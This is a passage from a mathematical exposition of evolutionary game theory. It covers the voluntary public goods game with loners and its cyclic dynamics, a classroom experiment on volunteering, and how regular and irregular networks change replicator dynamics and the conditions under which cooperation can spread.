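The gap depends on how many people stay out, but not on what they earn by staying out or on how many participants contribute.

Using the average group size would again give the wrong answer. With G = 5, r = 3 and half the population loners, a participant's group has three members on average, and in a group of three a contribution returns exactly what it costs. But F(0.5) is −0.04, so contributors already earn more than free-riders. Their gain in groups of two outweighs their loss in groups of four.

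### Simpson's paradox

When F(z) is negative, contributors earn more than free-riders on average across the population, even though free-riders earn more within every mixed group. The same is true in the compulsory game when r exceeds G.

Suppose r = 3, c = 1, every game has two participants, and half of all participants contribute. A contributor earns 2 with another contributor and 0.5 with a free-rider, for an average of 1.25. A free-rider earns 1.5 with a contributor and nothing with another free-rider, for an average of 0.75. Although a free-rider earns 1 more than the contributor in a mixed pair, free-riders earn 0.5 less on average because only they can be in a pair where nobody contributes.

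Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes an example in microbes, where a strain's share falls within every colony but rises overall because colonies that start with more of it grow larger.

The size of the effect depends on how often each kind of group occurs. In an example from Semmann (2003), *Human Cooperative Behavior*, with three participants and r = 3.6, contributors average 1.8 and free-riders 0.8. These averages are for equal numbers of groups with zero, one, two and three contributors. If groups instead form at random from a population split evenly between contributors and free-riders, groups with one or two contributors are each three times as common as groups with zero or three, and the contributors' lead shrinks from 1 to 0.2.

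### Two equations for the cycle

The quotient rule gives the equation for f directly, since f/(1 − f) is the ratio of contributors to free-riders:

df/dt = −cf(1 − f)F(z).

For the loners, consider what participants earn as a whole. Each contribution of c adds c(r − 1) to the group's total payoff, so when a game takes place the average participant earns c(r − 1)f. A participant finds a game with probability 1 − z^(G−1) and otherwise earns σ, just like a loner. The replicator equation for z is therefore

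dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(G−1))[σ − c(r − 1)f].

Whether f rises or falls depends only on z, and vice versa. With G = 5, r = 3 and c = σ = 1, contributors increase relative to free-riders when loners exceed 46 per cent of the population, and the loners' share falls when more than half of the participants contribute.

When most people are loners, games are small, so f rises. Once f passes one half, taking part yields a higher payoff than staying out, and the loners' share falls. Games then grow until free-riding again yields a higher payoff than contributing. This makes f fall, and once it drops below one half, people start to leave.

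### Why r = 2 separates two regimes

The sign-change rule of Peña and colleagues shows when this cycle has an equilibrium at its centre. F, written as a polynomial in the participants' share 1 − z, has the Bernstein coefficients 0, 1 − r/2, 1 − r/3, …, 1 − r/G. These are the net costs of contributing, per unit of c, in games of each size. If r is at most 2, none of them is negative, so F has no zero between 0 and 1. If r lies between 2 and G, the coefficients change sign once, from negative to positive, so F has exactly one zero, ẑ. The threshold is 2 because players get the largest return on their own contribution in a game of two, the smallest possible. If that return doesn't cover the cost of contributing, the return in a larger game doesn't either.

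For r ≤ 2, the ratio of free-riders to contributors always rises. Eventually too few participants contribute to make the game worthwhile, and the population approaches the all-loner state. But that state is not stable in the usual sense, because if a few newcomers arrive and most of them are contributors, they earn more than σ whenever they meet, and participation spreads. Free-riders then multiply, people drop out again, and the population returns to the all-loner state. A path that leaves a resting state and returns to the same one is called a homoclinic orbit.

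For 2 < r < G, there is one interior equilibrium, at z = ẑ and f = σ/(c(r − 1)). The general bound of Gokhale and Traulsen would allow 16 when G = 5. To see what happens around it, divide one equation by the other and separate the variables. The result is that

H = σ ln f + (c(r − 1) − σ) ln(1 − f) + ∫ cF(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − z^(G−1))] dz

stays constant over time. Think of H as the height of a hill above the square of possible values of f and z. The hill has a single peak, at the equilibrium, and falls away without limit towards the edges. The population moves along a contour line, and every contour line is a closed loop. So whatever mixture of the three types it starts with, the population eventually returns to it.

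### The equilibrium in groups of five

For G = 5 and r = 3, dividing F(z) by 1 − z reduces the condition F(z) = 0 to

7z³ + 4z² + z = 2,

which gives ẑ = 0.461. With c = σ = 1, half of the participants contribute, so contributors and free-riders each make up 27 per cent of the population. Contributing and free-riding pay equally well at this point because small and large games balance:

| Participants, including the player | Probability | Gain from contributing |
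|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.21 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.40 |

A population that starts with 20 per cent loners, 40 per cent contributors and 40 per cent free-riders cycles around this equilibrium. Over each cycle, the loners' share ranges from 20 to 74 per cent, and the contributors' share of participants ranges from 30 to 70 per cent. Very small cycles take about 18 units of time.

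Raising r has a surprising effect on the equilibrium:

| r | Loners | Contributors | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 26% | 64% |

A more productive pool draws more people in, but as productivity keeps rising, most of the added participants are free-riders. At equilibrium, the average participant must earn σ, and when each contribution is worth more, a smaller proportion of contributors is enough to provide that payoff.

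Paying loners more has the opposite effect. With r = 3, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 leaves the loners' share at 46 per cent, because σ does not appear in F, but contributors rise to 40 per cent of the population and free-riders fall to 13 per cent. Inviting ten people instead of five leaves the ratio of contributors to free-riders unchanged but raises the loners' share to 76 per cent. A participant's group then has about 3.2 members on average, almost the same as before.

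### Why nobody beats the loners

On a closed orbit, no strategy grows or shrinks in the long run, so all three types have the same time-averaged payoff, as in pairwise games with lasting coexistence. That payoff is σ, because loners always earn σ.

In the example, players earn an average of 1, although they would earn 2 if everyone contributed. Because they can stay out, they avoid the zero payoff of the compulsory game, but in the long run they earn no more with the public good than they could have earned alone.

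In pairwise games the average shares match the interior equilibrium, but here they need not, because the payoffs are not linear. Hauert and colleagues show that the average shares depend on the starting point, although the ratio of the contributors' average share to the free-riders' is always the same as at equilibrium. In their numerical calculations, the averages are closer to the all-loner state for larger cycles, probably because the population changes very slowly when almost everyone is a loner.

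### How easily the closed orbits break

Hauert and colleagues call their model "highly degenerate". Closed orbits require H to stay constant. If a small change to the model makes H rise slightly on every lap, the population spirals into the equilibrium, and if H falls slightly, the population spirals outwards. At the equilibrium in the example, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are ±0.34i. Their real part is zero, so the linear terms do not damp a disturbance. This is one of the borderline cases in which stability can differ between the Fermi rule and proportional copying.

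Other ways of choosing a strategy change the result. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2003) reports that when players switch to their best reply, most populations spiral into the equilibrium. If players always copy another player who earns more, the equilibrium may attract, repel or be surrounded by closed orbits, depending on the parameters.

Restricting who copies whom has a similar effect. In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025) split the population into two groups whose members all play together but copy only within their own group. Both groups face the same payoffs, so by the quotient rule their ratios of contributors to free-riders grow at the same rate, and an initial difference between the groups never fully disappears. If the groups start with identical shares, the orbits are closed as before. If the shares differ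 moderately, the population can settle at an equilibrium, but if nearly everyone in one group starts with the same strategy, both groups can spiral outwards. When the shares settle, the whole population has the same mixture of strategies as at the original equilibrium, so copying within groups stabilizes cooperation but does not increase it.

Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, which also has closed orbits, is just as sensitive. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) adds the difficulty of finding mates and the harmful effects of crowding, and one parameter then determines whether the equal mixture is attracting or repelling. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), payoffs vary randomly. When losses slightly outweigh wins, this noise can produce a stable limit cycle where the equation without noise has none.

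In a finite population, the orbits don't last even if nothing else changes, because chance moves the population from one contour line to another, with nothing to bring it back, until it reaches the edge. In *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, Masuda (2008) simulated 200 players with G = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. The swings grew until two strategies vanished, usually leaving only loners. When some players copied much faster than others, all three types survived for longer. Masuda notes that placing players on a lattice can also steady the oscillations.

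Mutation can bring back lost strategies. Traulsen and Hauert consider very rare mutations and very strong selection, so the population nearly always has a single type. One free-rider is certain to take over a population of contributors, and one loner is certain to take over a population of free-riders. A single contributor among loners has nobody to play with and earns σ, the same as the loners, so it has an even chance of being copied before it disappears. Once there are two contributors, they take over. The all-loner state therefore lasts twice as long as each of the others, so the population spends half its time there and a quarter in each of the other two.

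These proportions imply an average payoff of about c(r − 1)/4 + σ/2. For r = 3 and c = σ = 1 this is again 1, but with σ = 0.5 it is 0.75, well above the loners' payoff of 0.5. The result that no type earns more than the loners on average therefore depends on the orbits being closed, and can fail when they are not. The order in which the types replace one another is much more robust, because it depends only on which type does best when another is common.

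### A laboratory test

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested that order on people. According to Semmann's dissertation, 280 biology students played in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer drew six members of a group. Each could take a sure €1.25 or join the game. Those who joined decided whether to pay €1.25 into a pool, without knowing how many others were playing. The computer multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it among those who had joined. All choices were anonymous.

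During the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions that made one strategy look most common. In the eighth round, the first to show real decisions, the most frequent choice was as predicted: contributing in groups that had seen mostly loners, free-riding in those that had seen mostly contributors, and staying out in those that had seen mostly free-riders. Over the 50 rounds with real decisions on the screen, the most frequent strategy changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction.

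The model's equilibrium for G = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = c can be compared with the average shares in the last 30 rounds:

| | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | 42% | 32% |
| Contributors | 22% | 30% |
| Free-riders | 35% | 38% |

Free-riders earned an average of €1.46 per round and contributors €1.32, while the model predicts €1.25 for both. Only the free-riders' figure differed significantly from the prediction. The payoff formulas were fairly accurate, giving about €1.48 and €1.33 for the shares of students who actually chose each strategy. The discrepancy lies in how people responded to the payoffs. Taking part paid better than staying out, so under the replicator equation the loners' share should have kept falling, but the average shares hardly changed during the last 30 rounds. Semmann suggests that the students were less averse to risk than expected, which would explain why so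 few were loners.

The experiment supports the cyclic order more strongly than it supports the replicator equation. Students who had seen mostly free-riders could work out, without copying anyone, that the €1.25 for staying out was the better deal. Best-reply dynamics would produce the same order but spiral into the equilibrium instead of following closed orbits, and 50 rounds in groups of 14 are too few to tell the two apart. The experiment also had no groups with compulsory participation, so the conclusion that volunteering kept contributions unusually high rests on a comparison with other experiments, in which contributions usually decline.

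Some later experiments measured the effect of voluntary participation. Boun My and Chalvignac found that an attractive exit option raised contributions and helped to sustain them. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) used a one-shot game to separate two possible reasons, that people may choose whom to join and that they may threaten to leave. The threat of leaving was more effective. The model of Hauert and colleagues includes no such threat, because its loners decline every invitation whatever the others do.

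## How does a fixed network of neighbours change the equation?

In a large well-mixed population, a player who copies somebody is unlikely to play against that person next. On a fixed network, a player who has just copied a neighbour shares that neighbour's strategy and will face them in the next round. Neighbours are therefore not a random sample of the population, so the multinomial average gives the wrong payoffs.

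The standard model uses a regular graph, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, k. Each plays a two-player game with every neighbour, adds up the k payoffs, and competes only with players nearby. Games in which a whole neighbourhood plays as one group follow the same logic but need longer formulas.

### How alike neighbours become

Let q_(j|i) be the probability that a neighbour of an i-player uses strategy j. Under random mixing, it equals x_j. To find it on a network, suppose for now that payoffs have no influence and that each player copies a random neighbour once per unit of time on average.

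Let u measure how alike neighbours are. With probability u a neighbour has the player's own strategy because of past copying, and otherwise the neighbour is like a random member of the population. This means that

q_(i|i) = u + (1 − u)x_i, and q_(j|i) = (1 − u)x_j for any other strategy j.

Take two neighbours, Ann and Ben, and wait until Ann next copies somebody. With probability 1/k she copies Ben, and the two then match. Otherwise she copies one of her other k − 1 neighbours, who is two steps away from Ben. If likeness passes independently along each link, players two steps apart have a likeness of u². So u stops changing when

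u = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k)u².

One solution is u = 1, which would mean that no two neighbours ever differ. The other is u = 1/(k − 1), and a mixed population settles there, because likeness grows below that value and shrinks above it. Putting it into the formula for q_(i|i) gives

q_(i|i) = x_i(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1),

which is the result that Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derive for any number of strategies. The assumption about independent links is the heart of pair approximation, a method that tracks neighbouring pairs and estimates every larger pattern from them.

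With k = 4 and 10 per cent contributors, q_(C|C) is 0.4. A contributor then has 1.6 contributing neighbours on average, against 0.4 under random mixing. The same calculation for other values of k, still with 10 per cent contributors, gives these average numbers of contributing neighbours:

| Neighbours (k) | Around a contributor | Around a free-rider | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
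| 4 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

Contributors have only slightly more than one extra contributing neighbour compared with free-riders, however many neighbours (k) each individual has. That extra neighbour matters a lot when k is 4 and hardly at all when k is 100.

Because payoffs influence copying, the calculation is useful only if u settles before the shares change much. Copying without regard to payoffs quickly rearranges the strategies but leaves their shares the same on average, since an i-player beside a j-player is as likely to be copied as to copy. Only payoff differences move the shares in a particular direction, at a rate proportional to the selection strength δ. If strategies start in random positions on a network with k = 4, u reaches 0.24 after one unit of time and 0.32 after three, close to its final value of 0.33. With δ = 0.01,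 contributors in the game described next (with b = 5 and c = 1) need about 120 units to grow from 10 to 20 per cent. Under weak selection, one can therefore treat u as settled at every moment, so the shares are again the only variables.

### When contributors spread

In the donation game, a contributor loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. A free-rider loses nothing and gives nothing. In a well-mixed population where everyone plays k such games, contributors earn kc less than free-riders and die out, however large b is.

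On a network, the outcome depends on who competes with whom. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, 1 − δ + δ × payoff. In social terms, a person replaces their strategy with a neighbour's, with a slight preference for neighbours with higher payoffs.

Suppose a contributor and a free-rider compete for the same place. Both were neighbours of the dead player, so both received the same help from it, if any. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, which include (k − 1)q_(C|C) contributors for the contributor and (k − 1)q_(C|D) for the free-rider. The difference is (k − 1)u, which equals one. So the contributor receives b more from one extra contributing neighbour and pays kc for helping all its own neighbours. It has the higher payoff if b − kc is positive, or

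b/c > k.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived this condition. The corresponding equation for the share of contributors x is

dx/dt = δ((k − 2)/(k − 1)) x(1 − x)(b − kc).

The factor (k − 2)/(k − 1) appears because a contributor competes with free-riders less often than it would if its competitors were chosen at random. With four neighbours, help that costs 1 spreads if it is worth 5 to the recipient and disappears if it is worth 3. Contributors spread less easily when they have more neighbours, because the cost rises with k but the advantage is still only one extra contributor.

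Ohtsuki and colleagues compare the condition with Hamilton's rule, by which natural selection favours helping relatives if b/c exceeds one divided by their relatedness, with 1/k taking the place of relatedness. They also tested the condition in simulations with 100 and 500 players, starting each run with a single contributor in a random position. If payoffs had no effect, contributing would spread to the whole population with probability 1/N. In a million runs of each setting, it did so more often than that only if b/c was greater than k. In small populations where players had many neighbours, b/c had to exceed k by some margin.

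### Why comparing with a neighbour gives a different answer

Under pairwise comparison, a random player picks a random neighbour and copies it with the probability given by the Fermi rule. When a contributor and a free-rider compare payoffs, they are now neighbours themselves. The contributor still has one extra contributor among its other k − 1 neighbours, but the free-rider has the contributor itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help on average, b cancels, and the contributor is behind by kc. The equation is

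dx/dt = −(δ/2)((k − 2)/(k − 1)) kc x(1 − x).

This is the equation for a well-mixed population in which everyone plays k games, with the rate of change multiplied by (k − 2)/(k − 1). With four neighbours, contributors still die out for every value of b, but at two thirds of the speed.

Birth-death updating, which is the Moran process with the offspring replacing a random neighbour, gives the same result. A birth changes the strategies' shares only when the parent and the neighbour it replaces use different strategies, so competition is again between direct neighbours. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) find that under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours contributors on a regular graph, however they are arranged at the start, so the result is not an artefact of pair approximation. Wang and colleagues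 show that in games with more strategies and larger groups, too, players compete with their neighbours under pairwise comparison and with their neighbours' neighbours under death-birth updating.

A rule called imitation combines the two kinds of competition. A random player reconsiders and either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to the fitness of everyone involved, itself included. Comparisons between two of its neighbours favour contributors by b − kc, and comparisons between the player and a neighbour count against them by kc. These enter the equation with weights k and 2, so the total is

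k(b − kc) − 2kc = k[b − (k + 2)c],

and contributors spread if b/c > k + 2.

### The replicator equation on graphs

The same reasoning works for any two-player game. Let a_ij be what an i-player earns against a j-player, and consider pairwise comparison first. Multiplying q_(i|i) by k − 1 gives (k − 2)x_i + 1. In other words, the i-player's other k − 1 neighbours are equivalent to one player of its own kind and k − 2 random members of the population. Its total payoff when it compares itself with a neighbouring j-player is therefore (k − 2)f_i + a_ii + a_ij, where f_i is the average payoff in the well-mixed game. The j-player earns (k − 2)f_j + a_jj + a_ji. Dividing the difference by k − 2 gives

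f_i − f_j + (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(k − 2).

Call the last term m_ij. Averaging over the possible competitors and dropping a constant that affects only the speed gives the equation of Ohtsuki and Nowak:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i + g_i − f̄), with g_i = m_i1 x_1 + … + m_in x_n.

A regular network thus has the same effect as adding m_ij to each entry of the payoff table and then letting everyone mix at random. The correction depends on the updating rule:

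| Updating rule | Correction m_ij |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, birth-death | [a_ii − a_jj + (a_ij − a_ji)]/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [a_ii − a_jj + (a_ij − a_ji)/(k + 1)]/(k − 2) |
| Imitation | [a_ii − a_jj + 3(a_ij − a_ji)/(k + 3)]/(k − 2) |

Under death-birth updating, the i-player and the j-player have not played each other, but both have played the player who died. Given that its neighbours use i and j, pair approximation implies that the dead player used i with probability 1/k and j with probability 1/k, and was otherwise like a random member of the population. Averaging their payoffs over these cases produces the second row. In the donation game, adding this correction turns the contributors' disadvantage of c into

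k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)],

which is positive exactly when b/c > k.

A strategy's payoff against itself counts for more on a network, because its users cluster. Under death-birth updating, this payoff has k + 1 times as much weight in the correction as the payoffs the two strategies earn against each other. All the corrections shrink towards zero as k grows. They also cancel in the population average, since m_ji = −m_ij, so f̄ is the same as in the well-mixed game. However, f̄ is no longer the average payoff players actually earn, because they meet their own kind more often than they would in a well-mixed population.

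In a well-mixed population, adding a constant to any column of a pairwise payoff table leaves the dynamics unchanged. With the network corrections, this remains true under pairwise comparison but not under death-birth updating. In the donation game, the benefit b is such a constant, since everyone who meets a contributor receives it. Simplifying the table before moving the game to a network can therefore remove the benefit that would have let contributors spread.

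With two strategies, the correction adds a fixed amount to the payoff difference. In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 6, the difference changes from 2 − 3h to 2 − 3h + m, where m is the correction for hawks against doves. The equilibrium share of hawks becomes:

| Updating rule | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, birth-death | 100% | 83% | 71% | 67% |
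| Imitation | 33% | 45% | 58% | 67% |
| Death-birth | 0% | 30% | 56% | 67% |

Clustering makes hawks fight one another more often, which lowers their share under death-birth updating. Under pairwise comparison, a hawk has also just taken 4 from the dove it competes with, and this slightly outweighs the harm from clustering. So whether a network makes a population more peaceful depends on how its members update their strategies.

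Ohtsuki and Nowak find a similar dependence in a game between two drivers trapped by a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and shovelling costs c, or c/2 each if both shovel. Death-birth and imitation updating always increase the share of shovellers, but birth-death updating does so only if b/c > 3/2.

Networks can also help a population reach the better of two conventions. Suppose two A-players earn 2.8 each and two B-players earn 2 each, while in a mixed pair A earns 0 and B earns 1. In a well-mixed population, A must start above 53 per cent to take over. When each player has three neighbours, this threshold falls to 38 per cent under death-birth updating but rises to 58 per cent under pairwise comparison.

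### Three strategies on a network

With three strategies, a network can change the stability of an equilibrium as well as its position. Ohtsuki and Nowak give this version of rock-paper-scissors:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strategy 2 earns | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 earns | −1 | 6 | 2 |

In a well-mixed population, the shares spiral away from an equilibrium at 50, 21 and 29 per cent and approach the heteroclinic cycle along the edges of the triangle. With three neighbours and death-birth updating, the equilibrium moves to 22, 11 and 67 per cent, and the population spirals into it. Imitation also makes the equilibrium stable, but birth-death updating does not.

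This happens because the strategies earn different amounts against themselves. In the ordinary game, where every tie pays 0, the corrections increase wins and losses by the same amount. The larger of the two stays larger, so the spiral cannot change direction. If the game is also zero-sum, only the speed changes, and the orbits stay closed.

Clustering with players of the same strategy is a disadvantage when different strategies need each other. *Evolution of trust in structured populations* (Wang, 2023) studies investors, who entrust one unit to a partner, and two kinds of trustee. In one example, a trustworthy trustee returns 1.8 units and keeps 1.8, while an untrustworthy one keeps 2 and returns nothing. No exchange takes place between two investors or between two trustees. When all trustees are trustworthy, investors make up 31 per cent of a well-mixed population at equilibrium. With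 four neighbours each, they make up 27 per cent under death-birth updating, 23 per cent under imitation and 12 per cent under pairwise comparison. Once untrustworthy trustees appear, investors die out under all three update rules, as they do in a well-mixed population.

### Where pair approximation stops working

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, no triangles and weak selection. In their review *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) stress that the approximation ignores all information beyond pairs.

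If Ann and Ben are neighbours and share another neighbour, the three form a triangle. When Ann copies the shared neighbour, she copies somebody one step from Ben instead of two, so the calculation of u is wrong. Longer loops cause similar errors. On an infinite tree, a single path connects any two players, and the likeness across two links is exactly u². A finite tree is awkward to simulate because it has a boundary, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used random regular graphs, in which short loops become rare as the population grows. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) found that pair approximation for group games agreed with simulations on random regular graphs but differed systematically from them on some other networks.

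The formulas also need k to be at least 3, since they divide by k − 2. When k = 2, the players form a ring and u is 1. A lone contributor's descendants always form one unbroken block on the ring, so players with different strategies meet only at the block's two ends. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated this case separately and found that the condition under death-birth updating is still b/c > 2.

If selection is strong, the shares change before u has settled, so a single equation for the shares is no longer enough. Wang and colleagues mention versions of pair approximation for strong selection, but these have no concise formulas and are not exact. Simulations are the main tool for studying strong selection.

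Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to hold on many networks with unequal numbers of neighbours, with the average number in place of k, but could not prove it. Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proved part of this conjecture for death-birth updating. On a wide range of large networks, including ones that do not look like trees, the shares follow a replicator equation if δ is much smaller than 1 but much larger than 1/N. As with the copying rules for well-mixed populations, selection must be weak, but not so weak that chance overwhelms it. The constants in Chen's equation depend on the network in ways that are often hard to calculate. The proof does not show that the average number of neighbours is enough to determine them, and exact calculations for finite networks suggest that it is not.

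### Exact conditions from shared ancestry

These exact calculations use coalescent theory, which population geneticists developed to trace genes back to common ancestors. If payoffs have no influence, each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from a neighbour earlier, and so on. This ancestry, traced back in time, is a random walk on the network. When the walks from two players meet, the players have a common ancestor and therefore the same strategy. The longer the walks take to meet, the more time the two players spend with different strategies.

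Let τ_ij be the expected number of steps until walks from players i and j meet, if at each step one of the two walkers moves, chosen by a coin toss. If p_il is the probability that a walker at i moves to l, then τ_ii = 0, and for two different players

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_l (p_il τ_lj + p_jl τ_il).

There is one such equation for each pair, or N(N − 1)/2 in all. Because they are linear, a computer can solve them exactly.

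Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, use the solution to find out when a single contributor, placed at random, has a better than 1/N chance of taking over under death-birth updating. Let t_n be the average meeting time for the two ends of a random walk of n steps, starting from a player chosen in proportion to its number of neighbours. For weak selection, the condition is

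b(t_3 − t_1) > c t_2.

A contributor competes with players two steps away, and t_2 is the time during which the contributor pays the cost and the competitor does not. The contributor receives help from players one step away, while the competitor receives it from players three steps away. The difference t_3 − t_1 is how much longer the contributor has a contributing neighbour than the competitor does. If this difference is positive, contributors need b/c to exceed t_2/(t_3 − t_1). If it is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough.

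In a row of four players, the walks take on average 2.1 steps to meet if they start from an end player and its neighbour, 3.3 from the two middle players, 4.6 from players two places apart and 5.6 from the two ends. Averaging gives t_1 = 2.52, t_2 = 1.52 and t_3 = 2.90. t_2 is the smallest because a two-step walk often returns to where it started. The threshold is 1.52/0.38 = 4, although the players have only 1.5 neighbours on average. Of the six connected networks of four players, this is the only one on which contributors can ever do well.

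For regular networks of any size, the equations reduce to a threshold of

(N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

This threshold approaches k as the population grows. It does not depend on triangles in the network, so the b/c > k rule is more reliable than its derivation suggests. The formula also explains why contributors did worse than the rule predicts in simulations of small populations. With ten neighbours per player, the threshold is 12.25 for 100 players and 10.4 for 500. If every player has at least half the population as neighbours, selection never favours contributors.

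On irregular networks, the threshold depends much more on how the players are connected than on their average number of neighbours. A star, where one hub connects to many otherwise unconnected players, never favours contributors. Joining two large stars by their hubs lowers the threshold to 2.5, and joining them by an outer player from each lowers it to 3. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks with 100 to 150 players. In 29 per cent of them, no benefit was large enough to favour contributors. In the others, the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours, often far above it. Even two networks in which the players have the same numbers of neighbours can have different thresholds.

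Strong ties between pairs help contributors most. Suppose each player in a large population has eleven neighbours, and interacts with and copies one of them ten times as often as each of the others. The threshold is then 3.6, compared with 11 for equal ties. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, show that when all players have the same total strength of ties, a single "effective degree" can describe the network's effect, so a network with many links may behave as if it had few. For zebras and wild asses, they found that a network of all observed associations behaves like a well-mixed population, while one that emphasizes preferred companions can favour contributors.

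The condition is exact only for weak selection, although it predicted simulations well when contributing reduced fitness by up to 2.5 per cent. For arbitrary selection strength, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Unlike a replicator equation, the theory gives only the strategy that chance and selection together favour in the long run, not how the strategies' shares change along the way.

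Wang and colleagues divide the method into three steps. The updating rule determines a general condition, the game determines which meeting times enter it, and the network determines their values. Changing the network means repeating only the last step, but changing the updating rule means repeating all three. If payoffs are linear in the neighbours' strategies, the condition involves meeting times only for pairs. More complicated games may require them for sets of three. A population of 100 has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

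Even tracking pairs becomes computationally demanding in large populations, because 1,000 players form about half a million pairs and 5,000 form about 12.5 million. Wang and colleagues report that a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 players, and that the largest populations solved so far have about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate 160,000 players on a square lattice.

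## When does a network change the effect of punishing free-riders?

In the pool-punishment game, free-riders eventually take over a well-mixed population. A larger fine may delay this but does not prevent it, because once nearly everyone free-rides, a free-rider almost never meets a punisher and the size of the fine hardly matters. On a network, even a rare punisher meets the same neighbours repeatedly, so a large enough fine can make a population of free-riders unstable.

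### A replicator equation for group games on a network

Wang and colleagues place the players on a regular graph with k neighbours each. Every player hosts a game with its neighbours and joins the k games that they host, so it plays k + 1 games, all with the same strategy. With four neighbours, each player takes part in five games of five players each.

Strategies spread by pairwise comparison of total payoffs. Under weak selection, the resulting equation is

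dx_i/dt = (δ/2) x_i (π_i − π_i′),

where π_i is the average total payoff of an i-player and π_i′ is the average total payoff of an i-player's neighbours. The neighbours' payoff replaces the population average of the ordinary replicator equation.

Both payoffs still come from multinomial sampling, but with the neighbour probabilities q_(j|i) in place of the shares x_j. In the game that an i-player hosts, a composition of co-players has probability

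[k! / (k_1! … k_n!)] q_(1|i)^(k_1) … q_(n|i)^(k_n).

If a neighbour with strategy l hosts the game, the player's co-players are the host and k − 1 others. Each of these others uses strategy j with probability q_(j|l), because they are neighbours of the host rather than of the player.

With the earlier shares of 0.5 for contributors, 0.3 for free-riders and 0.2 for punishers, every player in a well-mixed population meets two contributors, a free-rider and a punisher with probability 0.18. On a graph with k = 4, the probability of meeting this group in a player's own game is 0.14 for a contributor, 0.12 for a punisher and 0.09 for a free-rider. A free-rider's own game includes at least one punisher with probability 0.44, compared with 0.59 in a well-mixed population, because on average more than half of its neighbours are also free-riders.

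For n strategies, the equation requires (2n − 1)n different average payoffs, or 15 for three strategies. Under death-birth updating the number grows as n³. Each average is still a sum over compositions unless it can be simplified algebraically. In a later review, Wang and colleagues say this equation completes a line of research that began with two strategies and two players.

### Counting co-players

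When payoffs are linear, the equation reduces to a count of co-players. With k = 4, a player takes part in five games with four co-players each, which gives 20 co-players if a person is counted once for every shared game. Suppose an i-player compares itself with a neighbouring j-player.

- The two share the games that they host, so the neighbour counts twice. Among the neighbour's other three neighbours there is, on average, one extra j-player, whom the i-player meets once. That makes three j-players.
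- The i-player's own other neighbours include one extra i-player, whom it meets twice. Their neighbours include another, whom it meets once. That makes three i-players.
- The remaining 14 are equivalent to random members of the population.

For other values of k, the first two numbers are still three, and the number of random co-players is (k − 2)(k + 3).

This explains why the network makes no difference to the plain public goods game. A contributor and a neighbouring free-rider both have three contributors, three free-riders and 14 random players as co-players, so they receive the same amount from other people's contributions. They differ only in the contributor's own five contributions, each of which costs c and returns rc/5. The contributor earns more only if r exceeds 5. For any k, the share of contributors x follows

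dx/dt = [δ(k − 2)(k + 1)/(2(k − 1))] x(1 − x)(rc/(k + 1) − c),

which is the well-mixed equation at a different speed. Contributors spread only if r > k + 1, exactly as they do when everyone mixes at random.

The equivalence depends on the updating rule. Under death-birth updating, the two competitors are not direct neighbours, and the contributor benefits from two more contributions by co-players than the free-rider does. Contributors spread if r exceeds (k + 1)²/(k + 3), which is 3.57 for k = 4. Wang and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison partly because it removes this effect, so any difference between the network and the well-mixed population that appears when a third strategy is added must come from that strategy.

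The equivalence also fails for some linear games. If b_ij is the amount that each co-player using strategy j adds to the payoff of a player using strategy i, the equivalence holds in a two-strategy game only when b_11 + b_22 = b_12 + b_21. The hawk-dove game does not meet this condition, so a network shifts its equilibrium even under pairwise comparison.

### Peer punishment

A peer punisher contributes to the pool and pays α each time it fines a free-rider β. Let r = 3, c = 1, k = 4 and α = 0.7, and suppose that nearly everyone free-rides.

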